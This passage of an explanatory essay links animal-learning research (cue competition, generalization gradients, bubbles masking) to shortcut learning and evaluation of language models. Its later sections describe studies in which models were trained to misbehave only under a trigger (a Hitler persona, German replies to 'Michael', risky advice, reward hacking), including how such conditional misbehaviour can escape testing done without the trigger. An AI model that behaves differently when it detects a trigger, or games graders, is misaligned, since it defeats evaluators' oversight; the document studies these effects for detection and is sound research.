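Δ*V*ᵢ = *β**x*ᵢ²(*λ* − Σ*V*),

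which is the Rescorla–Wagner rule with a salience of *x*ᵢ². An input that is twice as large is therefore four times as salient. In the worked example, the strong cue could simply be an input with twice the value of the other.

Salience decides the final strengths in that example because the two cues always appear together, so any pair of strengths adding up to 1 predicts the reward perfectly. Suppose the more salient cue sometimes appears alone, without reward. Then only a strength of 0 for that cue and 1 for the less salient one fits every trial, and a linear learner eventually reaches those values whatever the saliences. If such trials are rare, though, training may stop before it does.

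### What deep networks add

Pavlov's laboratory trained dogs to respond to each of two cues alone but not to both together. The Rescorla–Wagner rule cannot learn this pattern because it adds the strengths of the individual cues. If the two cues are equally salient and all three kinds of trial are equally common, it gives each cue a strength of about 1/3 and the pair 2/3, so the pair gets the strongest response when it should get none. A deep network can learn the pattern because its hidden layers combine the cues in ways that a weighted sum cannot. These layers also affect which cues the network relies on.

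One such preference is *simplicity bias*. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) cites work by Shah and colleagues and others in which networks relied more on features with a simple linear relation to the label than on features that needed a more complex calculation. In some cases they did so even though the simpler feature predicted the label less well.

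Another is *gradient starvation*, which Pezeshki and colleagues described in 2021. A network learns some useful features and fails to learn others that would also help. The usual training method for classifiers changes the weights in proportion to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gives to the correct label. With two categories, *p* starts at about 0.5. Once an easy feature has raised it to 0.99, the same example changes the weights only a fiftieth as much, so features that are slower to learn get little further training. This is close to blocking, except that the error never quite reaches zero.

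Hermann and colleagues separated two properties that these accounts tend to mix. *Predictivity* is how reliably a feature indicates the label. *Availability* is how easily a network can extract the feature from the input, which is close to salience. They generated data with an intended feature that predicted the label correctly 90 per cent of the time and a shortcut that did so less often. They made the shortcut more available by multiplying its size in the input, by a factor of up to 64 in some experiments.

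Some reliance on the shortcut was reasonable because the two features were correlated, so the researchers compared each network with the statistically best classifier and counted only the excess reliance as bias. Linear networks showed little bias. Networks with a nonlinear hidden layer showed more, and deeper networks showed even more. If the shortcut was available enough, these networks relied on it more than on the more predictive feature.

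A mathematical analysis of very wide networks with one hidden layer gave the same pattern. A linear network was equally sensitive to both features whatever their availability. A network with ReLU units, a common nonlinear type that outputs zero for negative inputs, was more sensitive to the feature with the larger value of

*a* × *μ*,

where *a* is the feature's size in the input and *μ* measures how far apart its average values are in the two categories. For features that are right 90 and 85 per cent of the time, *μ* is about 1.28 and 1.04, so the weaker predictor should win once it is about 1.24 times as large. The analysis relies on several approximations and gives the direction of the preference but not its size, which may be very small near that point.

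The result also held for images. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square whose colours both indicated the category, and a standard image network favoured the larger shape even when its colour was the less reliable cue. In photographs of birds, networks relied on the background more than its predictivity justified. Shrinking the background or removing its colour made the networks better at classifying birds shown against the wrong background.

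### Tie training

If a shortcut wins because it always agrees with the intended cue, developers can add examples in which only the shortcut varies. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues do this with *tie training* in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (2026). They pair equally good answers that differ in spurious features and label one the winner at random. A developer can also include each pair twice, with each answer winning once. Either way, the spurious features do not predict which answer in a tie is labeled the winner.

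The worked example shows why this helps. Suppose the spurious cue has a salience of 0.4 and the intended cue 0.1, so that ordinary training leaves them with strengths of 0.8 and 0.2. The spurious cue is then presented alone with a target of 0, which for a choice between two answers means no preference. The error is −0.8, so the spurious cue's strength falls by 0.32 to 0.48. On the next ordinary trial the total is 0.68, which leaves an error again and lets the intended cue gain strength. If both kinds of trial continue, the spurious cue's strength falls to 0 and the intended cue's rises to 1.

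Palladin had done something similar with dogs. He kept following the compound with acid but sometimes presented the stronger stimulus alone, without acid. The stronger stimulus lost its effect on its own, while the compound worked as well as before.

Relative validity is a looser match to tie training. Wagner's group held constant how often X was followed by reward and changed how well the other cues predicted reward, whereas tie training changes how well the spurious cue itself predicts the outcome. In both cases, a cue loses control over behavior when it adds nothing to what a better cue already predicts.

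#### The theorems

Moya and colleagues analysed *direct preference optimisation*, which trains a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. They assumed that the model's score for an answer is a weighted sum of fixed features and that training changes the scores only slightly.

The first theorem in *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better* (Thornley, Semendinger and Moya, 2026) is that training will generally leave some weight on a spurious feature, even with unlimited data, if the feature is more common in preferred answers or is correlated with the intended features. Thornley and colleagues stress that this holds even if none of the preference data is wrong.

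The two effects have opposite signs in the equation for the final weight, and they cancel if the spurious features add nothing to what the intended features predict. If people chose only by true value, with random errors of the kind that the Bradley-Terry formula assumes, unlimited data would bring the spurious weight to zero. The word "generically" in the theorem covers this exception, which makes the general claim less alarming than it sounds. But real preferences are unlikely to fit the formula exactly, and real training uses limited data.

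The second theorem is that ties reduce reliance on spurious features, given a further technical condition. In the simplest case, let *q* be the share of ordinary pairs in the training data, and let the spurious features vary *k* times as much in ties as in ordinary pairs, measured by variance. The spurious weight then shrinks to at most

*q* / [*q* + (1 − *q*)*k*]

of its former size. With a quarter of the data as ties and *k* = 5, that is 37.5 per cent.

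#### The experiments

A small neural network trained on artificial data was about 25 per cent accurate when the researchers reversed the spurious correlation. Increasing the ordinary training data from 2,000 pairs to 128,000 did not change accuracy, but it rose to about 70 per cent when ties made up a quarter of the data.

They also trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model, to choose the better of two hotels. Price, distance and star rating determined which hotel was better. Details such as the building's age and the size of the lobby did not, but they were correlated with quality in the training data.

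| Training data | Correlation as in training | Correlation removed | Correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 92.3% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
| Ordinary pairs and ties | 92.4% | 82.9% | 86.7% |

Adding an equal number of ties with little contrast in their spurious details raised accuracy to just 77 per cent when the correlation was reversed, so the improvement did not come only from extra data.

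The model trained with ties did better when the spurious details' correlation was reversed than when it was removed. This is odd, because a model that still relied slightly on those details should do worse on the reversed test. Perhaps the reversed test was easier, or training with ties had given the model a slight bias toward the opposite details.

Some ties also change the model more than others. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) show in *Selective Tie Learning* that a tie has no effect if the model already scores both answers equally, just as a fully predicted reward has no effect in the Rescorla–Wagner rule. They therefore picked the ties on which the model had the strongest preference. In a similar hotel task, 500 ties chosen this way gave 92.1 per cent accuracy when the correlation was reversed, compared with 74.6 per cent for 500 chosen at random. A strong preference between two equally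 good answers is also direct evidence that the model relies on something it should not, so a developer could use the same pairs as test trials before training on them.

Labelling ties at random is a cautious choice. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) instead labels every tie against the style that the ordinary data favour, with weights chosen so that the two preferences cancel on average. This removes the style's direct advantage but not its correlation with factual content, so the method depends on limiting how far training goes.

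All these methods need someone to judge which answers are equally good. A rater swayed by flattery may judge a flattering wrong answer and a blunt correct one to be tied, and training on that pair would teach the model to ignore correctness. Tie training can weaken a shortcut that happened to go with good answers, but it cannot correct for raters who reward the wrong thing. The hotel experiments avoided this problem because the researchers defined quality themselves.

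### Where the rule fails

A salient cue sometimes helps an animal learn about a weak cue presented with it, an effect psychologists call *potentiation*. *Cue Competition & Extinction Effects*, an open textbook chapter, describes a 1979 experiment by Rusiniak and colleagues in which rats became ill after smelling a weak odour. Rats that had also tasted a strong new flavour later avoided the odour more than rats that had only smelled the odour.

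The Rescorla–Wagner rule cannot produce this result with any choice of saliences. When a weak cue is trained with a second cue, the second cue accounts for part of the prediction error, so the weak cue should never end up stronger than if it were trained alone. Alcalá, Prados and Urcelay (2023), in *Category Relevance Attenuates Overshadowing in Human Predictive Learning*, cite similar results from fear conditioning and from animals learning to find their way. They note that it has been hard to predict from learning theories when cues will compete and when one will improve learning about another.

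Salience also changes with experience, whereas *α* is fixed in the rule. Pigeons that had learned to use colour learned a new colour problem faster than pigeons that had learned to use the angle of lines. Alcalá and colleagues found a related effect in people predicting an outcome from colours and Chinese characters. The kind of cue that earlier training had made relevant was less prone to overshadowing.

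These failures matter for deep networks, whose hidden layers change during training, but not for linear networks, which follow the rule exactly because they are trained with it. In a deep network, learning an easy feature might build units that make a harder one easier to extract, which would resemble potentiation. Availability can also depend on the training data. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that a shortcut's measured availability rose with its correlation with the label, and that the measure could miss a shortcut that the network learned later than another.

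A developer can still use the rule to decide which cues to test first. Large, simple features that nearly always agree with the intended feature are the most likely shortcuts. The rule also suggests that adding more data in which the two agree will do little to remove these shortcuts.

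## Changing one feature by degrees

A cue-conflict test shows which of two cues the learner follows, but not how precisely it has learned that cue. A pigeon that pecks at green might peck just as readily at yellow. To find out, an experimenter moves the cue away from its trained value in small steps and measures the response at each step.

In 1956, Norman Guttman and Harry Kalish trained pigeons to peck a key lit by a single wavelength of light, such as 550 nanometres, a yellowish green. They then lit the key with other wavelengths, without giving food, and counted the pecks. The birds pecked most at the trained colour, and less as the wavelength moved away from it in either direction. The curve of pecks against wavelength is called a *generalization gradient*.

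### Steep and flat gradients

A steep gradient means the feature controls the response, because a small change in the feature makes a large difference to behaviour. A flat gradient means the feature does not control the response in the range tested. The learner may be ignoring the feature or unable to perceive the differences. To check, the experimenter can reward responses to one value of the feature and not to another. If the animal learns to respond differently, it can perceive the difference.

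A feature can also control one response even when the gradient for another is flat. Vom Saal describes a 1962 experiment by Hearst in which monkeys learned to press a lever and pull a chain. When Hearst changed the brightness of the light in the chamber, the monkeys pulled the chain at a different rate but pressed the lever as before. Anyone who had recorded only the lever presses would have thought that the monkeys ignored the light.

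The amount of training also matters. *Chapter 7*, from an online psychology textbook, describes how Hearst and Koresko trained pigeons to peck at a vertical line and then tested them with lines at nine orientations. The birds pecked at the vertical line about 50 per cent more than at a horizontal one after two training sessions, and more than three times as much after 14.

### Trials without the tone

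Guttman and Kalish's birds had seen only one colour in training, yet their gradients were steep. Herbert Jenkins and Robert Harrison (1960) got a different result with sound. Some of their pigeons could earn food by pecking whenever the lights were on, and a 1,000-hertz tone always came on with the lights. When the experimenters later varied the tone from 300 to 3,500 hertz, these birds pecked about equally at every pitch.

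Other birds also had trials with no tone, on which pecking earned nothing. Their gradients peaked clearly near 1,000 hertz. The birds never heard a second pitch in training, so these trials taught them only that the presence of a tone mattered, but their pecking came to depend on pitch too. Birds that had to tell 1,000 hertz from an unrewarded 950-hertz tone also had a peaked gradient.

Cue competition is a likely explanation, since the silent trials made the lit key a poorer predictor of food than the tone, but it does not explain why colour needed no such contrast. Pigeons see many colours before they reach a laboratory, so Riley and Leuin raised birds under light of a single wavelength, 589 nanometres. These birds still pecked more at a nearby wavelength than at a more distant one. But when Kerr, Ostapoff and Rubel raised birds with a single sound, their gradients for sound were flat.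 Experience therefore seems to matter more for some features than for others, and an experimenter cannot assume that training on one value will produce a steep gradient or a flat one.

### Peak shift

The strongest response can come at a value other than the rewarded one. In 1959, Harley Hanson rewarded pigeons for pecking at light of 550 nanometres but not at a somewhat longer wavelength. In the test, they pecked most at wavelengths shorter than 550. This is called *peak shift*, because the peak moves away from the unrewarded value. The shift was larger when the two training wavelengths were closer together.

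Mice that learn to avoid one tone and not another show a similar effect. In *Wide sensory filters underlie performance in memory-based discrimination and generalization*, when the two training tones were an octave apart, avoidance peaked at the tone the mice had learned to avoid. When the tones were closer together, the peak shifted away from the safe tone.

Peak shift matters for finding misaligned features because a test that uses only the trained values could miss the strongest response. Suppose developers reward polite answers and penalise slightly blunter ones. A model with peak shift would prefer answers more polite than any the developers had rewarded.

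It is unclear whether language models also show peak shift. Ghirlanda and Enquist, in *How training and testing histories affect generalization*, reproduced two known influences on peak shift with a simple network model of animal learning, which makes the effect plausible in networks that respond by similarity to past examples. But according to *Rule-based generalization and peak shift in the presence of simple relational rules*, people tend to show peak shift when something hinders them from using a rule, so a language model that had worked out a rule might not show it.

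### Sensitivity and readiness to respond

The vampire bats' curve of accuracy against loudness was a *psychometric curve*, which plots performance against the strength of a cue. For a yes-or-no response, a common form is

*P*(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*k*(*x* − *m*))),

where *x* is the strength of the cue, *m* is the strength at which the subject responds half the time, and *k* is how sharply the response rate rises around that point.

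A hungry pigeon may peck more at everything. If hunger adds the same amount to the log-odds of a peck at every cue strength, the whole curve shifts towards weaker cues, so its midpoint *m* falls but its slope *k* stays the same. If the bird instead becomes more sensitive to the cue, *k* rises.

With only two strengths, or with a cue that is either present or absent, *signal detection theory* can make a similar separation. It treats each trial as producing some amount of evidence, which varies at random around an average. The subject responds whenever the evidence exceeds its criterion. The cue raises the average, and *sensitivity*, written *d*′, is the size of that rise in standard deviations:

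*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*).

*H* is the response rate with the cue, and *F* is the rate without it. The function *z* converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0, 69 per cent becomes 0.5 and 93 per cent becomes 1.5. The criterion, measured from the average evidence without the cue, is −*z*(*F*).

Suppose a developer asks an assistant about false claims. In some conversations the user is certain that the claim is true, and in others the user gives no opinion. The developer then tests two retrained versions of the assistant. These figures are invented:

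| Assistant | Accepts claim, user certain | Accepts claim, no opinion | Sensitivity | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69% | 31% | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Version A | 93% | 69% | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| Version B | 93% | 31% | 2.0 | 0.5 |

Both new versions accept 93 per cent of false claims when the user is certain. Version A has only become more likely to accept claims in general, while version B has become more sensitive to the user's opinion. The difference between the two rates would be misleading here, because it falls from 38 points in the original to 24 in version A, as if the user's opinion had lost some influence.

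The calculation assumes that the evidence follows a normal curve with the same spread in both conditions. If it doesn't, *d*′ can change when only the criterion has moved. The developer can check this assumption by testing several strengths of the cue.

### Varying a cue in a prompt

To measure a gradient for sycophancy, a developer could keep a set of false claims fixed and raise the user's stated confidence in steps, from "I have a vague feeling that" to "I am absolutely certain that". The developer would run each version many times and plot how often the assistant accepts the claim.

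Unlike wavelength, confidence has no physical scale. The gap between "I think" and "I'm fairly sure" may be larger or smaller than the one between "I'm fairly sure" and "I'm certain", so the shape of the curve depends partly on the choice of phrases. Numbers are easier to space evenly. For example, the user could mention that one, two, four or eight friends believe the claim.

The expected shape of the gradient also depends on the kind of cue. Ghirlanda and Enquist (2003) reviewed gradients in species from insects to humans in *A century of generalization*. Responses usually peaked close to a familiar value when the stimulus changed without becoming stronger, as with colour, but often kept rising past the familiar value when its intensity changed, as with loudness. A user's confidence is more like loudness than colour, so the developer should include users who are more emphatic than any in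 the training data.

If the curve is flat, the developer can ask the model to rank the user's statements by how confident they sound. A correct ranking would show that the model can tell them apart. As with Hearst's monkeys, a second measure is also useful, because an assistant might reject a claim every time while the probability it assigns to accepting the claim rises from 1 to 40 per cent.

### How far a behaviour spreads around its trigger

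Training a model further on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can make it misbehave in unrelated conversations. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. One remedy is *inoculation prompting*, in which developers add to the training examples an instruction that asks for the bad behaviour or makes it seem acceptable. They leave the instruction out when people use the model, hoping that it will misbehave only when given the instruction. The instruction corresponds to the trained colour, and prompts that resemble it correspond to neighbouring colours.

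Dubiński, Betley and colleagues measured this spread in *Conditional misalignment* (2026). They trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on a mixture of harmless examples and 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, all with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". They trained ten copies with different random seeds and left out one in which the inoculation had failed. They asked each model its name 1,000 times under each of several instructions, using the answer format that had accompanied the Hitler examples.

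Most of the models almost never answered "Hitler" when given no instruction, but they did so nearly every time when given the training instruction. When the instruction was "When roleplaying, be funny!", some models never gave that answer and others gave it up to 90 per cent of the time. An average gradient would therefore describe few of the models, just as the average described few of Castro's pigeons.

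The opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also brought out the persona at substantial rates. This suggests that the models responded partly to the words, not just their meaning. When the researchers used a different inoculation prompt, about giving answers a well-known 20th-century person might have given, only instructions very close to that prompt brought the persona back.

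*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used an invented token as the trigger instead of an ordinary phrase, but the behaviour still spread. Negating the instruction or replacing the token with English synonyms often failed to prevent this, though the results varied widely between training runs. The negation result suggests that the model responds to the wording, but the synonym result suggests that meaning also plays a part. A tester should vary wording and meaning separately, using some prompts that reuse the words in an opposite sense and others that express the same idea in new words.

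The source of the training answers can also affect the gradient. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, again with an inoculation prompt. When GPT-4.1 had written the answers itself, the trained model gave misaligned replies to unrelated questions 11.6 per cent of the time under the exact prompt, and never under a harmless variant or an opposite one. When another model had written the answers, the rate under the exact prompt was 21.6 per cent.

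### Clean data that strengthens a trigger

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that adding harmless examples to the training data can tie a bad behaviour to a trigger rather than weaken it. Silent trials had a similar effect on Jenkins and Harrison's pigeons, bringing their behaviour under the control of the tone.

Researchers told Qwen3-8B, a small language model, to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The 5,000 resulting lists contained no German. The researchers then trained a fresh copy of the model on these lists. Earlier work had shown that a model can pick up another copy's traits from such data, but the trained copy never answered ordinary questions in German, even when the user was called Michael.

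The researchers next mixed in 100,000 clean lists, which the original model had written without the German instruction for users with other names or no name. The new model answered Michael in German 72 per cent of the time and never answered anyone else in German. Neither extra training on the original lists alone nor replacing all the clean lists with general instructions and answers had this effect.

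Clarke and colleagues offer a simple statistical model as an explanation. In the original lists, the number task and the name Michael always occur together, so either could account for the hidden trait. Training tends to attribute it to the task, which is a much larger part of the input. Clean examples contain the task without the trait, which leaves the name as the better explanation. The predicted share of the trait that appears when Michael asks an ordinary question is

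1 / [1 + *c*/*n*ₚ + *c*/(*a* + *q* × *n*꜀)],

where *n*ₚ is the number of original examples, *n*꜀ is the number of clean ones, and *q* is how closely the clean task matches the original, from 0 to 1. The constants *a* and *c* represent the resistance to attributing the trait to the task and to the name. With the researchers' illustrative values of 50 and 1,500, 5,000 original examples alone give about 3 per cent. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean ones gives about 76 per cent.

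The formula fits the general pattern, but it cannot explain why another small model, Gemma-3-4b-it, learned the trait from about 50,000 original examples with no clean data.

Without contrasting examples, the pigeons' gradient was flat at a high rate and the model's was flat at zero, because the tests differed. Jenkins and Harrison tested their birds with the key still lit, so the birds trained without silent trials pecked at every tone. Clarke's group tested the model on ordinary questions, without the number task, so a trait attached to the task did not appear. In both cases, training with contrasting examples that lacked a cue gave that cue control over behavior.

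Another of their experiments looks more like the work with pigeons. A model trained on risky financial advice misbehaved on every kind of prompt. When the researchers added a trigger and general instruction data to the training, the model misbehaved only when the trigger was present. If a developer tested this model without the trigger, the problem would seem to have gone away.

Dubiński and colleagues found the same pattern without inserting a code word as the trigger. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20 per cent of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to a set of general questions, including one from a user bored on a road trip. When the user was bored on a fishing trip instead, 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned.

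#### Three points on a gradient

In most of their experiments, Clarke's group compared prompts with and without the trigger. In one, they also tried a prompt that resembled the trigger. They trained Qwen3-8B on examples of *reward hacking*, in which an assistant satisfies the letter of a grading rule instead of doing the task well. These examples had an inoculation prompt saying that the only goal was to pass the grading script. The clean examples were the model's own ordinary answers to similar tasks, with a standard assistant prompt.

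| Share of reward-hacking examples | Exact inoculation prompt | Similar prompt | Assistant prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15.7% | 9.5% | 4.5% |
| 27% | 15.7% | 10.7% | 3.7% |

Before this training, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 4.3 per cent of the time with the exact prompt and 5.0 per cent with the similar one. When all the examples were of reward hacking, the rate with the exact prompt was only 6.7 per cent.

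The misbehaviour therefore spread about halfway to a prompt that the model had never seen and that did not mention reward hacking. The true gradient may be a little shallower than the table shows, because the researchers reported each run at the point in training when its rate under the exact prompt was highest.

Clean data that resembled the reward-hacking tasks had the strongest effect. The rate under the exact prompt was 9.7 per cent when general instructions replaced the model's own answers, and 6.0 per cent when mathematical word problems did. A developer who mixes harmless examples into suspect data should therefore test a model trained on the mixture, because testing one trained on the suspect data alone could find almost nothing.

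The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Don't Inoculate Everything* adds the inoculation prompt only to examples that show the unwanted trait, and uses safe examples without the prompt as a contrast. Even when unique safe examples made up only 1 per cent of the data, repeating them substantially reduced the trait's spread beyond the prompt. Mislabelling bad examples as safe quickly increased that spread, much as feeding the pigeons on some silent trials would have given them less reason to use the tone.

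In the German experiment, it is still unknown how the model's response changes as names become less similar to the trigger, "Michael". Clarke's group tested names such as Alice and Charlie, but none that resembled Michael. Testing "Michaela", "Mikhail" and "Mitchell" would show whether the model had learned to respond only to that name or also to similar ones.

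## Masking parts of the input at random

In random masking, the experimenter covers most of a picture, leaves different parts visible on each trial, and works out afterwards which parts helped the learner answer correctly. The result is a *classification image*, a map of the regions the learner's decisions depend on. Unlike plotting a generalization gradient, this method doesn't require the experimenter to choose which feature to vary.

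### From masks to a map

Gosselin and Schyns (2001), in *Bubbles*, introduced a version that other researchers have since used with pigeons, monkeys and rats. It has four steps:

1. Train the learner to tell two or more pictures apart.
2. Cover a picture with an opaque mask and open small round windows, the "bubbles", at random places.
3. Record whether the learner answers correctly, then repeat with new windows, usually thousands of times.
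4. For each point in the picture, add up how visible it was on the correct trials, and divide by the same sum for all trials.

If *m*ᵢ is the visibility of point *i* on a trial, from 0 (covered) to 1 (fully visible), the map's value there is

(sum of *m*ᵢ over correct trials) / (sum of *m*ᵢ over all trials).

If every point were either covered or fully visible, the map's value at a point would be the learner's accuracy on the trials when it could see that point. The experimenter adjusts the number of windows so that the learner makes some mistakes but still does better than chance, because a learner that was always right or always guessing would produce a flat map.

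Suppose a pigeon has learned to tell horses from cars, and the horse pictures have a copyright tag in the lower right corner. The experimenter divides one horse picture into quarters and tosses a coin for each quarter to decide whether to uncover it. There are 16 possible masks, and the bird sees each one 50 times. The bird is right 90 per cent of the time when it can see the tag, 70 per cent when it can see the horse's head but not the tag, and 50 per cent when it can see neither.

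| Quarter | Trials when visible | Correct | Map value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper left (head) | 400 | 320 | 0.80 |
| Upper right (sky) | 400 | 300 | 0.75 |
| Lower left (legs) | 400 | 300 | 0.75 |
| Lower right (tag) | 400 | 360 | 0.90 |

The bird is right on 600 of the 800 trials, so a quarter that makes no difference has a value of 0.75. The tag and the head both stand out, the tag more strongly.

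To test whether such differences could be due to chance, the experimenter shuffles the "right" and "wrong" marks among the trials and recalculates the map, many times. Here the shuffled maps would average 300 correct answers per quarter, with a standard deviation of about 6. The head's count of 320 is more than three standard deviations above that average, and the tag's count of 360 is nearly ten above it.

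Real maps have many more points, so some will pass the test by chance. In the rat experiments below, the researchers marked a point as important if its value was higher than 95 per cent of the shuffled values. An object covered about 28,600 points on average, so about 1,400 of them would pass even if the rat had guessed on every trial. Neighbouring points are usually visible together, so the points that pass by chance tend to form patches that look like features.

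### Rats and objects with lobes

Alemi Neissi, Rosselli and Zoccolan (2013), in *Multifeatural shape processing in rats engaged in invariant visual object recognition*, used the method on six rats. A rat licked a central sensor to make one of two objects appear on a screen, then licked the left or right sensor to report which it was. It got a drink for a correct answer. According to Rosselli's thesis, which gives the full procedure, the rats took 3 to 12 weeks to reach 70 per cent correct. The researchers then mixed masked trials with ordinary ones and collected at least 3,000 masked trials for each view of each object. The masks lowered the rats' accuracy from about 75 to about 65 per cent.

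One object had a large lobe on top and two small, overlapping lobes below. All six rats relied on the large lobe. When the windows showed the small lobes instead, the rats were more likely to mistake the object for the other one.

The second object had three long lobes of about equal size. Two rats relied on the tip of one lobe, three on two lobes, and one on all three. As with Castro's pigeons, animals that had passed the same accuracy test used different cues.

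The researchers then shrank, turned and shifted the objects. For three rats, the same lobes of the second object remained important in all or most views. The important regions moved across the screen with the object, so these rats were not just watching one patch of the screen for a change in brightness. The other three rats relied on different lobes in different views.

In *Object similarity affects the perceptual strategy underlying invariant visual object recognition*, Rosselli, Alemi and colleagues (2015) repeated the experiment with two objects that were more alike. Each had a large central lobe with three small ones attached in similar places. Only three of six new rats reached 70 per cent correct. The regions they relied on were smaller and more scattered, changed more between views, and differed more from rat to rat.

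Rosselli and colleagues conclude that rats rely on distinctive parts when objects have them, and otherwise learn something more specific to each view. Some of the scatter could also be noise, because these rats were right on only 55 to 60 per cent of trials with masks. If a rat either recognises the object or guesses, it scores 55 per cent by recognising the object on one trial in ten, and 65 per cent by recognising it on three in ten. The second set of maps therefore contained much less information for a similar number of trials. Noise cannot explain everything, however, since two of the rats relied on the upper part of one object in every view tested.

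### Cues that nobody suspected

The windows can open anywhere, including over the background, so a map can show that a region matters even if the experimenter never thought to test it. *Invariant visual object recognition and shape processing in rats* (Zoccolan, 2015) describes a study in which two monkeys learned to tell natural photographs apart. One of them relied on small patches of background instead of the foreground object, which an experimenter would have missed by removing parts of the object one at a time.

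The map depends on the task as well as the picture. Gibson, Wasserman and colleagues (2005) trained pigeons to sort photographs of human faces by expression or by sex. The birds used different features for the two tasks, and in both cases these overlapped with the features people used. Soto and Wasserman (2014), in *Mechanisms of object recognition*, report that both pigeons and people relied more on edges than on shading to recognize simple solid shapes.

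A map shows where the useful information is, but not what it is. *Linear and Non-Linear Visual Feature Learning in Rat and Humans* (Bossens and Op de Beeck, 2016) gives the example of a learner that uses the angle of a line. The map would highlight the line, but the experimenter would have to guess that its angle mattered. In the invented horse picture, the lower right quarter might contain grass as well as the tag. Removing the tag, or adding it to a car picture, would show whether the tag was the cue.

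### Masks can change the strategy

A learner that normally uses one cue may switch to another when a mask hides the first. The map then mixes the cues the learner normally uses with others it could use instead.

Zoccolan describes an experiment by Vermaercke and Op de Beeck in which rats learned to choose a square over a triangle. The map showed that they mostly used the lower part of the screen. But on trials when the mask covered it, the rats were still right about 70 per cent of the time, and a map made from only those trials highlighted the upper part.

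Murray and Gold (2004), in *Troubles with bubbles*, found a clearer case in people. They placed four discs, each with a piece cut out, at the corners of a square. When the gaps face inwards, people see a square with edges that are not there. Turning the discs slightly makes the square look fat or thin, and people had to say which. In another version, all the discs faced the same way, so no square appeared, but people could still answer from how the discs were turned.

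Earlier experiments left the whole picture visible and added faint random noise to it. In the version without a square, all three observers used only one disc, and five more people later did the same. When Murray and Gold used bubbles, their three observers each used two or three discs, apparently because they relied on whichever pieces the windows showed. Someone who had only the bubbles maps would have concluded that people normally compare several discs.

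The noise method also produces a map. For a choice between pictures X and Y, the experimenter averages the noise on trials when the learner answered "X" and subtracts the average on trials when it answered "Y". A point has a positive value if brightening it makes the learner more likely to answer "X".

Murray and Gold compared the two methods mathematically for a simple learner that multiplies the brightness of each point by a weight *T*, adds up the results with some random error, and answers "X" if the total is high enough. The noise map is proportional to *T*. The bubbles map is approximately

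*u* + *v* × blur[*T* × (X − Y)],

where *u* and *v* are constants, X − Y is the difference in brightness between the two pictures at each point, and the blur depends on the size of the windows. If the two pictures are equally bright at some point, the bubbles map shows nothing there, however much weight the learner gives it. With the illusory square, the noise maps showed that people used the empty space between the discs. Bubbles could not have shown this, because opening a window on an empty space reveals nothing.

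They therefore prefer noise in most cases. They also suggest a compromise that keeps the whole picture visible and makes each point's contrast slightly stronger or weaker at random. Bubbles can still help to find shortcuts because they tend to reveal unused cues, as long as the tester doesn't mistake these for the cues the model normally uses. A model may fall back on such a cue when its usual one is missing, which could cause trouble later.

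### Combinations, and cues with no location

Each value in a map is an average over whatever else was visible, so it can hide how cues work together. For example, a map may not distinguish a pigeon that is right 90 per cent of the time when it sees both the head and the tag, and otherwise guesses, from one that is right 90 per cent of the time when it sees either.

| | Accuracy with head visible | Accuracy with head hidden | Difference |
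|---|---|---|---|
| Needs both | 70% | 50% | 20 points |
| Accepts either | 90% | 70% | 20 points |

The figures for the tag are the same. The birds differ in overall accuracy, but their maps become identical if the experimenter rescales each one to run from 0 to 1, as the rat researchers did for display. To tell the birds apart, the experimenter has to calculate accuracy for each of the four combinations of head and tag. This is easy with four regions, which form six pairs, but a thousand regions form nearly half a million pairs.

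Small windows make the problem worse. If each part is visible on only one trial in ten, seeing the head raises the accuracy of the bird that needs both from 50 to 54 per cent. If the bird needed a third part as well, the gain would be less than half a percentage point, so an experimenter would need a huge number of trials to detect it.

A part of the input may also have an average effect of zero because seeing it helps when another part is hidden but does equal harm when that other part is visible. Bossens and Op de Beeck note more generally that the method finds regions that contribute to performance separately but misses those that matter only in combination.

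To study such combinations, they used shapes with a vertical bar and two side arms, each near the top or the bottom. In one task, the learner could choose correctly from the position of a single arm. In the other, the learner had to notice whether the two arms were level, so neither arm was useful alone. Rats learned the first task but not the second, whereas students learned the second faster than the first. The method's weakness at finding cues that exist only in combination may therefore matter more for people and capable networks than for rats.

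A cue spread over the whole picture is also hard to find. If a learner uses overall brightness or a texture that appears everywhere, almost any window gives it some of the information, so the map is nearly flat even though the learner is doing well.

### Masking the input of a network

In 2018, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko introduced a similar method for image classifiers, called RISE. It shows the network thousands of randomly masked copies of one picture and averages the masks, weighting each by the probability the network assigned to a chosen category. A probability contains more information than a right or wrong answer, so each trial is more useful than one with an animal. The tester can also choose a category the network gave wrongly to see which parts of the picture led to the mistake.

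Soon afterwards, Borji and Lin gave networks pure noise with no picture underneath, and averaged the patterns that a network put in each category. The averages looked somewhat like the categories. Because the noise contains no objects, this method does not depend on the tester's choice of pictures, but its averages, like others of this kind, mostly miss combinations.

*A deep neural network model of the primate superior colliculus* describes two masking tests of a network that recognises emotions in faces. One test covered a small part of the face at a time with a grey patch, and the other covered everything except random windows. The first shows which parts the network needs when the rest of the face is visible, and the second shows which parts are useful when most of the face is hidden.

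A network can complete masked trials much faster than a rat. The rats completed 300 to 400 trials a day, and collecting the masked trials for a pair of object views took about 16 daily sessions. A network that processed 100 pictures a second would get through 8.6 million a day. A developer can therefore make a map for every picture in a test set, and can also check pairs of regions. Looking at all the maps may be harder than making them. Lapuschkin's group missed the blue strips in their heatmaps.

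#### Masking words and sentences

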